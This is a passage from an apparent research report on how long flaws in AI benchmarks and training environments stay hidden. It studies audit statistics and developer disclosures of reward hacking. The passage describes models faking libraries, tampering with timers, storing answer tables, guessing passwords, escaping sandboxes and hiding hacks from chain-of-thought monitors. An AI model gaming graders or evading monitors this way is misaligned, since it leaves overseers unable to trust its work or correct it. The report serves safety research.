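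| Bugs fixed | Exponential | Weibull | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 5,195 | 5,326 | 5,884 |
| Within 10 years | 7,197 | 7,471 | 9,389 |
| Ever | 13,030 | 15,089 | 747,859 |

The three forecasts for five years lie within about 13% of one another, and those for ten years within about 30%, but the forecasts of the total number of bugs maintainers would ever fix differ by a factor of 57. The exponential curve implies that maintainers fixed 19% of that total in the first 18 months, while the lognormal curve implies 0.3%. Paina and colleagues write that the data give "no finite upper bound" on the number of bugs.

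When fitted to the first half of the record, the three curves predicted that maintainers would fix 928, 957 and 1,008 bugs in the second half. Maintainers actually fixed 1,049. The lognormal came closest, but this does not settle which curve to use, because a curve that is accurate for the next year can still be badly wrong about the next century. All three predictions were too low, so old bugs were running out more slowly than any of the curves implied.

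These projects supplied more than 2,400 dated fixes from a known starting point. The benchmark record has 25 reports from about a dozen environments, so a forecast for any one benchmark would be far less certain, even five years ahead.

### Estimating hidden flaws from overlapping searches

Capture–recapture doesn't use dates. Ecologists use it to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the fish they catch in a lake on Monday, return them, and count the marked fish in Tuesday's catch. If a third of Tuesday's fish are marked, Monday's catch was probably about a third of the fish in the lake.

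For two searches that find n₁ and n₂ flaws, with m flaws in common, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Of the defective tasks that Terminal-Bench 2.0's maintainers eventually repaired, Z.ai's audit had identified 11 and public reports 5, with an apparent overlap of 2. That gives an estimated total of 11 × 5 / 2 = 27.5. A third search later brought the number found to 28. The agreement is partly luck, since an overlap of 1 would have given 55 and an overlap of 3 about 18. The true total may also be higher than 28, which counts only the defects that the three searches found.

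The formula assumes that the two searches are independent and that all flaws are equally easy to find. If some flaws are easier to find than others, both searches find the easy ones, so the overlap is large and the estimate is too low.

Rajan's three attack runs on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 5.5 have this problem. The counts for each run (28, 29 and 28) and the overlap between them imply that 6 of the 35 hackable tasks were found in one run, 8 in two and 21 in all three. An average pair of runs shares about 24 tasks, which gives a Lincoln–Petersen estimate of 34, fewer than the 35 that the three runs found together.

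Chao's lower bound, named after the statistician Anne Chao, allows flaws to differ in difficulty. With k searches, D flaws found in total, f₁ found exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, it is

N ≥ D + ((k − 1) / k) × f₁² / (2f₂).

The idea is that rarely found flaws are the best guide to flaws that no search found. If many turned up only once, others have probably escaped by chance. If nearly all turned up repeatedly, few can have. For the three attacks this gives

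35 + (2/3) × 6² / (2 × 8) = 36.5.

Sonnet 5.5 could hack at least 36 or 37 of the 49 tasks if it kept trying with the same prompt, and after three runs it had already hacked nearly that many.

The other 12 tasks may not be sound, because repeated runs only reveal the hacks that this attacker can find. A task it can never hack adds nothing to f₁ or f₂, however many times the attack is repeated. If the older Sonnet 4, which found 11 hackable tasks in its single run, had found the same 11 in two more, f₁ would have been 0 and the formula would have put the minimum at exactly 11, although the newer model found 28 in its first attempt.

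Two methods can have no finds in common. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Rajan's one-shot attacks hacked one task, which was not among the five whose loose graders had accepted corrupted outputs. When the number of shared finds, m, is 0, the Lincoln–Petersen formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

Paina and colleagues provide the clearest test, because they could check repeated searches by AI models against bugs that people had found independently. They ran Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 five times on the same projects, and it reported 15,233 different problems. If every problem were equally easy to find, the estimated total within the AI model's reach would be 15,761, and the search would be 97% complete. Yet the five runs found only 26.7% of the bugs that the maintainers went on to fix.

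The equal-difficulty model also fitted very badly. A model with a core of recurring problems and an endless supply of rare ones fitted much better. Ten runs of another AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, show this pattern. The first five runs found 5,689 different problems, and the next five raised the total to 7,472. A finite project cannot contain endless bugs, so if the supply never ended, nearly all new reports would eventually be false alarms.

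Different models tend to miss the same bugs, so using several helps less than one might hope. Another model found a bug only 5% of the time when none of nine Luna runs found it, and 87% of the time when all nine did. A large overlap between models' findings can therefore make a search look more complete than it is. The same would apply to a benchmark audit by attackers from different companies.

### Which quantities the record can identify

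Suppose one benchmark had 20 flaws at release and people found all of them within 12 years. A second benchmark had the same 20 flaws and 180 more that no current method can detect. Both have produced the same 20 reports on the same dates, so no analysis of those dates can tell the two benchmarks apart.

Let N be the total number of flaws, F(t) the share of them found within t years, and τ the length of the observation period. The recorded latencies follow F(t)/F(τ), and the number of reports is about N × F(τ). Multiplying N by ten and dividing F by ten leaves both unchanged, so we can't determine N or F from the record alone. A constant-hazard model, for example, can estimate them only by assuming how F continues after the last observation.

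The record gives the latency of each flaw that people found, within the uncertainty of the dates. It also shows that ImageNet and the Atari games each had at least six flaws of the kinds in the table. At least three flaws went unreported for more than 11 years, if no earlier report of the Kangaroo problem exists. Repeated attacks show the minimum number of flaws that a particular attacker can reach. With enough cases and a plausible curve, one can also forecast the number of discoveries a few years ahead, provided the searchers do not change.

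We cannot estimate from the record what share of flaws nobody will ever find, or the mean latency of all flaws, which depends on that share. Estimating either would require outside information. For example, someone could plant a known number of flaws and count how many the usual users report. The result would apply to natural flaws only if the planted ones were equally hard to find, and people who plant flaws will tend to choose kinds they already know about.

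## What developers report about shortcuts in their own training runs

Developers have records of facts that outsiders can only guess at, such as when an environment entered training and what the model did in each session. Since 2025, some have published part of what they found in those records. For each shortcut they describe, it matters when and how someone noticed it, and how much training had already taken place.

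### Audits during the training of Avalon-M1

The fullest account comes from the company General Reasoning. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained a 120-billion-parameter model, which they place below the frontier in general ability. In each session, one copy of the model acts as chief executive and hires up to eight other copies as specialists, and all of them learn from a single reward for the group's result. The training mix had 147 environments with about 2.2 million tasks.

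The team audited the environments before training began and then kept auditing the logs. A new round took place every one to three days and covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. The auditors looked for four kinds of evidence:

- **Impossible events**, such as a session with two final results or a reward that was not a finite number.
- **Lost sessions**, which ended because the environment or the infrastructure failed.
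- **Suspicious commands**, such as reading the grader's files, searching the version history beyond the task's starting point, or fetching code from a hosting site.
- **Suspicious scores.** When many sessions end on exactly the same score, a constant answer usually explains it. The auditors also reconstructed the work of the three best sessions in each environment and checked what it really did.

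They confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it. Over the whole run they merged 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. The categories overlap, and these are the ones that bear most on the reward:

| Problem | Repositories with at least one fix |
|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages gave away part of the reference answer | 60 |
| Crashes and limits ended sessions | 49 |
| Wrong grading or broken tasks | 34 |
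| A constant or trivial answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| Agents passed the work to an existing program | 15 |
| Agents could recover the solution from files, history or the network | 14 |
| Reward for pointless or passive play | 11 |
| Agents stored the answers in a table | 2 |

Crashes can distort the reward even though they are not shortcuts. If the environment records a crashed session as a score of zero, the model learns as if its work had been wrong. Zarov and colleagues point out that these zeros tend to follow particular behaviours, so they bias the policy as well as adding noise.

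The 60 environments that revealed part of the answer make up 41% of the 147, if the paper counts environments the same way in both places. Most of these leaks came from messages meant to help the agent. An agent that fails often gets another attempt, so the environment returns an explanation of what went wrong, which can include the expected answer or the marking scheme.

### Leaks in open training sets

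Several of the leaking environments are public, so other developers can train on them too. After each failed attempt, SWE-rebench V2 listed every hidden test by name and showed whether it had passed. SWE-smith inserted the bug for each task as an uncommitted change, so one Git command displayed the bug and another removed it. In 519 of the 2,698 tasks in the MiMo coding set, the finished program was still on another branch of the repository.

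General Reasoning found that the copies of SWE-Gym and OpenSWE it used included the full version history, which contained the official fix. Users had already reported the same leak in SWE-bench in September 2025. The flaw in SWE-smith is separate from the weak tests that let wrong fixes into its training data, so strengthening the tests would not have removed it.

### Constant answers that earned much of the score

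In one environment, agents had to write a graphics driver. Some tests required the driver to compile small graphics programs, and in 93% of the visible cases the correct result was a failure. The three highest-scoring drivers reported failure every time. They scored between 0.71 and 0.76, with about 80% of that coming from this shortcut, while the best legitimate driver scored 0.37.

In another environment, agents wrote an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers. Printing "error" for every input earned 28.74 points, three quarters of the best legitimate result. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended with exactly that score.

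A scoring formula can block constant answers and still reward guessing. One environment asked agents to accept valid cryptographic inputs and reject invalid ones. If a is the share of valid inputs accepted and b the share of invalid inputs rejected, the environment awarded credit in proportion to

a × b.

Accepting everything gives 1 × 0 = 0, but flipping a coin for each input gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In a simulation, a coin-flipper earned about 12,200 points, eight times as many as a partly complete reference program. Zarov and colleagues recommend a measure called Youden's J for such tasks:

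a + b − 1.

This gives 0 for accepting everything, 0 for rejecting everything, 0 on average for coin flips and 1 for a perfect program.

### Hacks that moved after a repair

Agents still copied the fix in OpenSWE after the later version history was removed. In one audit after that change, agents downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions had an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. In SWE-rebench V2, network downloads accounted for 11 of the 19 perfect scores.

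Cutting off the network would have solved this, but many tasks need it to install software, so the team built a filter outside the sandbox that checks each request by site, path and type. The filter still needed care because a public registry of Go packages also serves later versions of the code that an agent is supposed to fix.

The same pattern appeared in the C compiler task, where agents had to write a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The sandbox contained the test programs and gcc, a standard compiler, so an agent could run gcc on every test program and store the answers in a table. The designers had expected this, so the grader also tested each compiler on altered copies with different variable names and spacing. One agent removed names and spacing from each program before looking it up. Its table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while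 the best compiler written without a shortcut scored 289. Deeper changes to the programs made the table fail 98.6% of the time, but Zarov and colleagues consider freshly written test programs the only complete fix.

Some shortcuts come from what the model already knows, so fixing the sandbox cannot remove them. In a cricket-betting environment based on past matches, the agents won 61.8% of their bets, although the odds implied a win rate of 57.5%. The difference is consistent with the model remembering some of the results from its earlier training.

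### Whether the policy is the most thorough auditor

Zarov and colleagues conclude that "the policy is the most thorough auditor", because many kinds of flaw were first found during training and not in code review. The compiler table supports this conclusion. A person reading the grader's code would have seen the altered test programs and might have considered the problem solved. Agents still had an incentive to try a table, and many attempts in which to find one that worked.

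However, a shortcut can go unnoticed even when a policy uses it. A trick that raised scores moderately, used no suspicious commands and never reached the top three in its environment could pass all four checks. The auditors also describe weaknesses that no agent is known to have used. For instance, they worked out that an agent could hide its changes by replacing several of the sandbox's own tools at once, though they had never seen one do so in training.

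A flaw can be discovered late even if it was easy to find. One agent submitted a "Rust" database server that just started a server written in Python. The sandbox meant to prevent this had never been active, because it failed under the permissions in use and the grader continued without it. Trying to start Python inside the sandbox before launch would have revealed the fault.

The paper does not report how many of the 305 fixes were prompted by training sessions rather than code review, or how much effort went into review before launch. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that training exposed many flaws the earlier review had missed.

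Repairs also had costs. In 23 environments the team had to correct checks that blocked honest work or faults that hid its results.

### Reports from OpenAI and METR in 2025

In 2025, OpenAI published a report on hacks it had seen while training a frontier model. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* (2025), an essay that collects such cases, describes one of these hacks. The model had to repair a program until all its tests passed. After an error involving pandas, a data-handling library, it wrote a fake version of pandas. It then replaced 19 other files with stubs until the tests passed.

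OpenAI also found that a second model could catch many hacks by reading the first model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. But when researchers penalised the model for reasoning that revealed a hack, it mostly stopped mentioning its hacks but kept hacking almost as often. In separate experiments, Anthropic found that this kind of monitoring missed many hacks. The essay suggests that those hacks may have been so simple that the model did not need to reason about them in writing.

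METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 before its release and found attempted reward hacking in 1% to 2% of all task attempts. One task was to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip. The model copied the output of the reference program, which had just run, and called this a "cheating route" in a code comment. Later it tampered with the timer, which let it record any speed. This kind of test can reveal a habit that a model has by the end of training, but not which environment the model learned it in or when.

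Sometimes the developer does not notice a shortcut. Sakana AI built an agent that speeds up code for graphics chips. Its checker ran the reference program before the agent's program. One of the agent's programs did no calculation and returned the answer that the reference program had left in memory. Independent researchers discovered this after Sakana had released the system.

According to the essay, many examples had turned up in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models by 2025 but fewer in Google DeepMind's Gemini models, and it was unclear whether Gemini hacked less or people had tested it less. The number of published cases depends on who looks and who publishes, so it is a poor guide to which developer has the cleanest environments.

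### Anthropic's production runs

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack rewards until late in training. It then began building monitoring tools, which grew from a few classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training.

In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had apparently picked up the habit in environments whose prompts did mention one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model from three days earlier, which had not yet learned these habits, and changed the environments before resuming training. The habits were therefore at most three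 days old when Anthropic noticed them, although the flaws in the environments may have been much older.

By spring Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. The automated review flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each flag. In April the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems that ranged from reward hacks to broken tasks, and readmitted them only after repair. It also found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training. Better detectors alone would not have removed those environments sooner, because they had already been flagged.

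Anthropic had also found that it accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought in some runs, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its reasoning. It traced the error to several misconfigurations. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critical essay, speculates that many groups were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake. Anthropic said its code had become messy over time, which fits that explanation but does not confirm it.

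Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, contains the most detailed disclosure about a single group of environments. In some training tasks, the model had to operate a computer through its screen. A small share of these tasks began with a login page but gave the model no password. Models that guessed common passwords such as "admin123" could get past the page and earn reward, and some also created new access keys for themselves.

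People reading transcripts noticed this relatively early in the run. Anthropic then tested for the behaviour on computers that had not had the problem in training. All the Claude models it tested tried to guess a password every time, and Mythos 5.1 attempted more serious intrusions in about 20% of sessions. The earlier models may have guessed because their training had the same flaw, or because models tend to guess when they have no other way to proceed.

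A full audit of the computer-use environments followed. About half of them either rewarded hacking or made a hack possible, and Anthropic withdrew those from future runs until it could improve them. Anthropic says its checks before training missed the problems because it had tested the environments with older models that were too weak to find some of the hacks, and because it had not retested old environments after improving its tests. Weaker models have since found more of these hacks when given more computing time and better instructions.

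The half can't be compared directly with the earlier 10%, because the 10%, from April, covers the whole production mix and includes ordinary faults. Mythos 5.1's knowledge runs to June 2026, so its reinforcement learning probably happened after the April freeze. If so, a group of badly flawed environments got into the next run despite a month of checking and a new certification process.

### What a low rate of detected cheating covers

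Anthropic also used a model to judge how often cheating earned reward during training. On a large family of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 obtained reward by cheating in about 0.06% of sessions, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. The judge flagged attempts to cheat far more often, in roughly 20% to 28% of each model's sessions on the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with recent models.

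The 0.06% figure counts only shortcuts in which the model obtains answers or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. It does not count wrong fixes that pass a weak test. It also excludes any cheating that the judge, another Claude model, classifies as honest work.

A second measure shows how testing only on older environments can miss a flaw that arrives with a new one. Anthropic searched for sessions in which a model used or looked for passwords and keys that it should not have had. On a fixed set of older environments, which allows a fair comparison between models, the rate was below 0.01% for every model, and Mythos 5.1 had no cases. Over Mythos 5.1's full training mix, which included newer environments, the rate was 0.43%.

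### From learned hacks to wider misbehaviour

Undetected shortcuts matter partly because they can affect a model's behavior outside the environment where it learned them. Zarov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which found that models that learned to hack production coding environments also misbehaved elsewhere, for example by sabotaging work and pretending to share their trainers' aims. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers one possible explanation, that the model learns to treat the evaluator as something separate from the task, which it can then exploit in other settings.

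Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and Hubinger tested the link more directly in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026). They trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's real environments. Monitoring had caught hacking in some of these during at least one real run, and quality reviews had found the others hackable. The model hacked in training, and in simulated tests it broke out of its sandbox, stole passwords and attacked other companies' systems to obtain an answer key. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack.

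The model misbehaved when there was a clear grader or score to satisfy but otherwise appeared well behaved. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current task. They note that ordinary behavioural tests would hardly have revealed that anything was wrong. Passing such tests is therefore weak evidence that a model's training contained no widely exploited shortcuts.

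The experiment used only environments known to be hackable, whereas a normal run mixes them with many sound ones. Another model simulated the results of the attacks. None of the released Claude models that Anthropic tested in the same cybersecurity simulations misbehaved as badly. The study shows that rewarding a large amount of hacking can cause severe misbehaviour, but it does not establish how much is needed.

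Work outside the companies has found weaker effects. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) studied the question at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and made their models and code public. A reader commenting on their post pointed out that misbehaviour was rare in all but one of the tests and that the margins of error were fairly wide. The reader also noticed an apparent conflict over a proposed remedy, telling the model during training that hacking is allowed so that it does not associate hacking with disobedience. This helped in Anthropic's study, but in the new one, models told to "please hack" misbehaved the most on average.

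### An incident that took seven months to find

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed sandbox during an evaluation. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records for anything similar. The search covered evaluations, not training, but it is one of the few cases where a developer has reported both when a model's behaviour occurred and when it was discovered.

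Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents on 30 July. In each, a partner company had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, and a Claude model had broken into real systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR's independent investigation. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months even though Anthropic had the complete record.

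Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including some from training. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The company suspects reward hacking in training is the main reason some of its models try to escape sandboxes more often than others, but has not confirmed this.

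Reading the model's reasoning would not have caught every case. When Anthropic tested a new reasoning monitor on the incidents, the monitor missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true.

Tests by outsiders may become less informative too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of attempts, and in 53% when the prompt added that the task was part of a benchmark. The same addition lowered the newer Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%. In peralice's wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 misreported numbers in its own code, but it at first seemed so honest that the few cheating verdicts looked like grading errors. These were quick tests, and peralice calls the results tentative.

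### The missing dates

The disclosures say more about how long a model used a shortcut than about how long the flaw had existed:

| Case | How people noticed | First exploitation to discovery | Introduction to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avalon-M1, 305 fixes | Audits before and during training | Not given; audits every one to three days | Not given |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Not given | Not given; noticed late in training | Not given |
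| Claude Mythos Preview | Odd notes and disclaimers | At most three days of training | Not given |
| Mythos 5.1, computer use | People reading transcripts | Not given; noticed early in the run | Not given |
| Anthropic's January incident | A set of transcripts missed by the first search | About seven months | Not given |

Detection latency cannot be calculated for any of these cases. The three days for Mythos Preview are also a favourable example, because the model's notes to an imaginary reviewer were easy to notice. An environment that Anthropic had used in several earlier runs could have contained the flaw all along.

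It is just as unclear how much the developers checked. General Reasoning gives the number of its environments and the approximate size of each audit, but not how many sessions the run produced, so the share it examined is unknown. Anthropic reports that it flagged more than 10% of its production environments and about half of its computer-use environments, but gives no totals for either. The experiment by Qi and colleagues used 80 environments, which shows only that Anthropic knew of at least 80 hackable ones. Anthropic also does not say how many flags its reviewers wrongly dismissed or how long those environments remained in use.

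For each flaw, a developer could publish the month the environment entered training, the month someone first flagged the flaw, and the number of runs in between, without naming the task. These dates would reveal much less about the developer's training priorities than a list of environments would.

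## How far the benchmark record applies to frontier training

Outsiders cannot date the flaws in private training environments, so any estimate of how many remain hidden has to start from public benchmarks. The argument has four steps:

1. Flaws in public environments went unreported for years although many people used them.
2. Private training environments contain flaws of the same kinds.
3. Developers' checks miss some of them.
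4. The missed flaws change what models learn.

The dated cases show that flaws can last for years under heavy use, though not that most do. Their median latency of three years does not apply to private training, because developers deliberately look for flaws, while benchmark users were mostly comparing scores. Private environments are known to contain flaws. Zarov and colleagues audited theirs before launch and still merged 305 fixes during training, and Anthropic found that about half of its computer-use environments rewarded hacking or made it possible. The disagreement is over how much developers' checks miss and whether it matters.

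### Reasons to expect more hidden flaws

Thousands of researchers knew ImageNet, but only a handful of people may have read a private training environment. Frontier training also involves far more tasks to check. Engineers took 404 hours to repair or retire 480 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, or about 50 minutes per task. At that pace, the 2.2 million tasks in Avalon-M1's training mix would take one person about 900 working years, so developers have to check samples or use models for most of the reading.

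Many tasks come from the same template or supplier, so one mistake can affect hundreds of them. In the public training set TMax-15K, Zarov and colleagues found that 982 tasks lacked a reference program they needed. This repetition also helps auditors, who can notice the mistake in any of the affected tasks and may be able to fix them all with one repair.

Graders have become more complicated too. ImageNet's scoring program compares two labels, which leaves little room for error. Rajan describes a task in Terminal-Bench 4.1 that requires a proof in Lean. An attacking model wrote its own tactic (a small program that builds steps of a proof) that switched off Lean's final check, and the verifier accepted the result.

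Stronger models also find shortcuts that weaker ones miss. On the same 49 SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found more than twice as many hackable ones as Sonnet 4. An environment that passed its audit last year may therefore fail with the next model, even if its code hasn't changed.

### Reasons to expect fewer

Training is a more intensive search for shortcuts than most benchmark users carried out. When a trick earns high reward, the policy repeats it, and a trick that appears often in the logs is easier to notice than one that appears once. Even ordinary attempts reveal weak tests. Before training on short Python tasks, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task to find tests that accept wrong answers. Programs written during training later revealed weak tests on 74 tasks where this check had found none. Zhang could see this only because a stricter set of tests was available for comparison.

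Developers also keep complete logs, pay for audits and can retire a bad environment within days. ImageNet had no comparable owner. Some recent benchmarks suggest that careful construction helps. Rajan attacked four of them with Sonnet 5.5, generally once with the tests hidden and once with them visible:

| Benchmark | Tasks attacked | Hackable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 100 | 23 |
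| DeepSWE 1.1 | 112 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 62 | 2 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 67 | 1 |

On the two Terminal-Bench releases, the attacks worked only when the model had read the verifier. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, another 35 tasks accepted a patch that Rajan could not confirm as right or wrong. The measured rates are minimums, from one attacker with very few attempts. Still, they range from 1% to 23%, so it seems unlikely that all new environments are about equally exploitable.

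### When a policy uses a flaw and nobody notices

Strong optimisation makes exploitation more likely, but it leads to detection only if the behaviour looks wrong to someone.

A partial fix is harder to spot than a faked test result, which may look wrong at a glance. In the training data that NVIDIA released in October 2026, Rajan found a program that was supposed to draw random items from a stream but still returned the first items in their original order. It had passed its tests and looks like an ordinary programmer's mistake. In two other tasks, the tests covered only unrelated changes from the same original update, so a patch that did not address the issue earned full reward.

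The reward curve cannot reveal such cases. Let p be the share of answers the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The average reward is p, but the share of correct answers is

p × (1 − q).

If p rises from 0.50 to 0.70 while q rises from 0.10 to 0.50, the reward goes up by 20 points, but correct answers fall from 45% to 35%.

Moya and colleagues proved that the verifier's record alone cannot show whether any accepted answers are wrong. They also proved two stronger results. Even someone who knows that some accepted answers are wrong cannot reliably identify them from the record, and no automatic correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer wrong answers without risking the correct ones. This is because swapping which accepted answers are right and which are wrong would leave the record unchanged, so an update that helps in one case would do harm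 in the other.

These proofs assume that nobody has any information about correctness apart from the verifier's decisions. An auditor who understands the task does, and can use it when reading the answers. But if 1% of accepted answers use a shortcut, the auditor has to read about 300 of them, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of seeing a shortcut, and must then recognise it.

Models can do this reading, but they seem to find the errors of strong models hard to spot. In an exploratory test, Zhang gave two models pairs made up of a correct program and a wrong one that had passed weak tests. The test measured how often the judge would rank the wrong program as more suspicious, where guessing gives 50%:

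| Judge | Programs by a small model | Its own programs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89% | 62% |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 79% | 64% |

Each judge did about as badly on the other's programs as on its own, so leniency towards its own work probably does not explain the drop. The two columns use different sets of programs, and the test covered only two judges and simple Python tasks. If the pattern holds more widely, an audit that works well on a small model's mistakes will miss more of a frontier model's mistakes.

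### How many flaws survive repeated audits

Suppose each round of auditing notices a given flaw with probability d. If the rounds are independent, the share of flaws left after k rounds is

(1 − d)ᵏ.

The result depends heavily on d:

| d | Left after 10 rounds | Left after 60 rounds | Rounds needed to find half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60% | 5% | 14 |
| 0.005 | 95% | 74% | 139 |

Both values of d are illustrative, because no developer has published the data needed to estimate it. At Avalon-M1's pace of one round every one to three days, 60 rounds would take two to six months. Two developers could follow that same schedule, and one could end up with 5% of its flaws still hidden and the other with 74%. The number of audits alone is therefore a poor guide to how many flaws remain.

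Replacing environments often has mixed effects. If a developer retires each environment after k rounds, the average share of its original flaws still hidden while it is in use is

(1 − (1 − d)ᵏ) / (k × d).

With d = 0.05, this is 32% for environments that last 60 rounds and 80% for those that last 10. Replacing environments quickly limits how long any one flaw can influence training, but it also means models train mostly on environments that auditors have barely checked.

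The formula is too optimistic if the same auditor keeps missing the same flaws. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave three models six known bugs in widely used software. Each model received the file or files containing the bug and had three attempts to identify it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of its 18 attempts, a Claude Opus model in 1, and Kimi K2 in none. (The paper labels the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier it lists appears to belong to the older Opus 4.)

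GPT-5.5's average success rate was 28%. If that had been its chance on every bug, it would have missed about two of the six after three attempts at each. Instead it missed four, because all five successes came from the same two bugs. If the six had been equally hard, the successes would have been this concentrated only about 1% of the time. GPT-5.5 also found one of the other four by accident while looking for a different bug in the same file.

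Each stage of an attempt had a 15-minute limit, and newer models with larger budgets would probably find more flaws. But any auditor is likely to find some flaws almost every time and others almost never. An average d hides this difference, and more rounds with the same auditor will mostly find the first group again.

### What long scrutiny missed in old software

Heavily reviewed software is one test of whether enough scrutiny would eventually leave few shortcuts in the most important training environments. Specialists have spent decades searching such software for flaws, and AI models searched it again in 2026.

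The oldest published find is the flaw in OpenBSD, which *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains. In 1998, OpenBSD added a feature that lets the receiver of a message report which parts have arrived. The code keeps a list of the gaps. It checked that the end of each reported range was plausible but did not check the start. That omission is usually harmless, but an attacker could choose a start so far away that the subtraction used to compare positions overflowed. The code then treated the start as both before the gap and after everything received so far. It deleted the only gap, tried to add another to the empty list, and crashed.

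The flaw in FFmpeg, the video library, also needs an input that ordinary use never produces. Each frame of a video consists of numbered slices, and the code used the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". A real frame has a few slices, but an attacker can build one with 65,536, whose last slice has the reserved number. The mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports five million automated runs of the faulty line. Presumably none of them included a frame with enough slices, much as many NetHack runs never triggered the Oracle task's verifier.

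Other finds show the same range of ages:

- **curl**, a program for transferring data, had a flaw from March 2001 until June 2026. The security company AISLE found that the program could keep using an existing connection after the user had changed the certificate that proves their identity.
- **Linux** had a flaw from 2003 in the code that shares files over a network. According to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, the kernel could write a message of 1,056 bytes into a space of 112.
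- **EDK II**, the open-source code behind most server firmware, had a flaw that Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) dates the faulty calculation to April 2008. A Google system flagged it in May 2026, and an Anthropic model found it independently in September.

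Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* that maintainers had revised the EDK II code four times, security auditors had reviewed it, and fuzzing projects had tested it heavily with random inputs.

curl also shows how little one clean audit can prove. In May 2026 its lead developer announced that a scan by Anthropic's Mythos model had produced one confirmed vulnerability. AISLE adds that the scan covered 176,000 lines of code and that the vulnerability was of low severity. The announcement set off a wave of research, and the next release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities. AISLE found six of them, including the one from 2001, which must have been in the code that Mythos scanned. AISLE sells a competing product and has an interest in this comparison, but the dates do not depend on its opinion of Mythos.

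These cases show that serious flaws can survive long scrutiny, but they cannot show how many do, because people publicise the oldest and most surprising finds. Carlini and colleagues believe reviewers have already removed almost all the trivial bugs from such heavily audited code.

The software record could understate or overstate how long reward shortcuts survive in training. Memory errors like those in OpenBSD and FFmpeg are easy to confirm, since a tool can show that the program crashed or wrote to the wrong place. No comparable tool detects wrong work that passes a weak test, so it may be harder to find. But ordinary users gain nothing by sending a video frame with 65,536 slices, whereas a policy gains reward every time it uses a shortcut. The software record therefore probably overstates how long a high-reward shortcut would survive. It is a closer match for flaws that yield little reward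 or that a policy rarely reaches.

### Whether undiscovered flaws matter

Even if many flaws remain, they may do little damage. The best evidence of this is Zhang's experiment on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. Models trained with weak tests finished only 0.20 points behind models trained with stricter ones. Zhang registered the design and main analysis in advance, which prevents a researcher from choosing a favourable comparison afterwards. The upper limit for the gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point loss that Zhang had set as the threshold for harm.

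Zhang examined all 2,821 programs from the main model that the verifier accepted but the stricter tests rejected, and found real bugs in about 48%. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faults in the stricter tests. Training compares answers in groups, and in about 12% of the groups with any accepted answer, all the reward went to programs that failed the stricter tests.

The wrong programs may have done little harm because they had little in common. On the task that produced the most of them, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so there was no single trick to learn. Zhang also doubled training to 800 steps for two other models and found no growth in the share of wrong programs, though for one of them the test was too weak to rule out a modest increase. The longer runs reused the same 250 tasks, and Zhang tested only small models.

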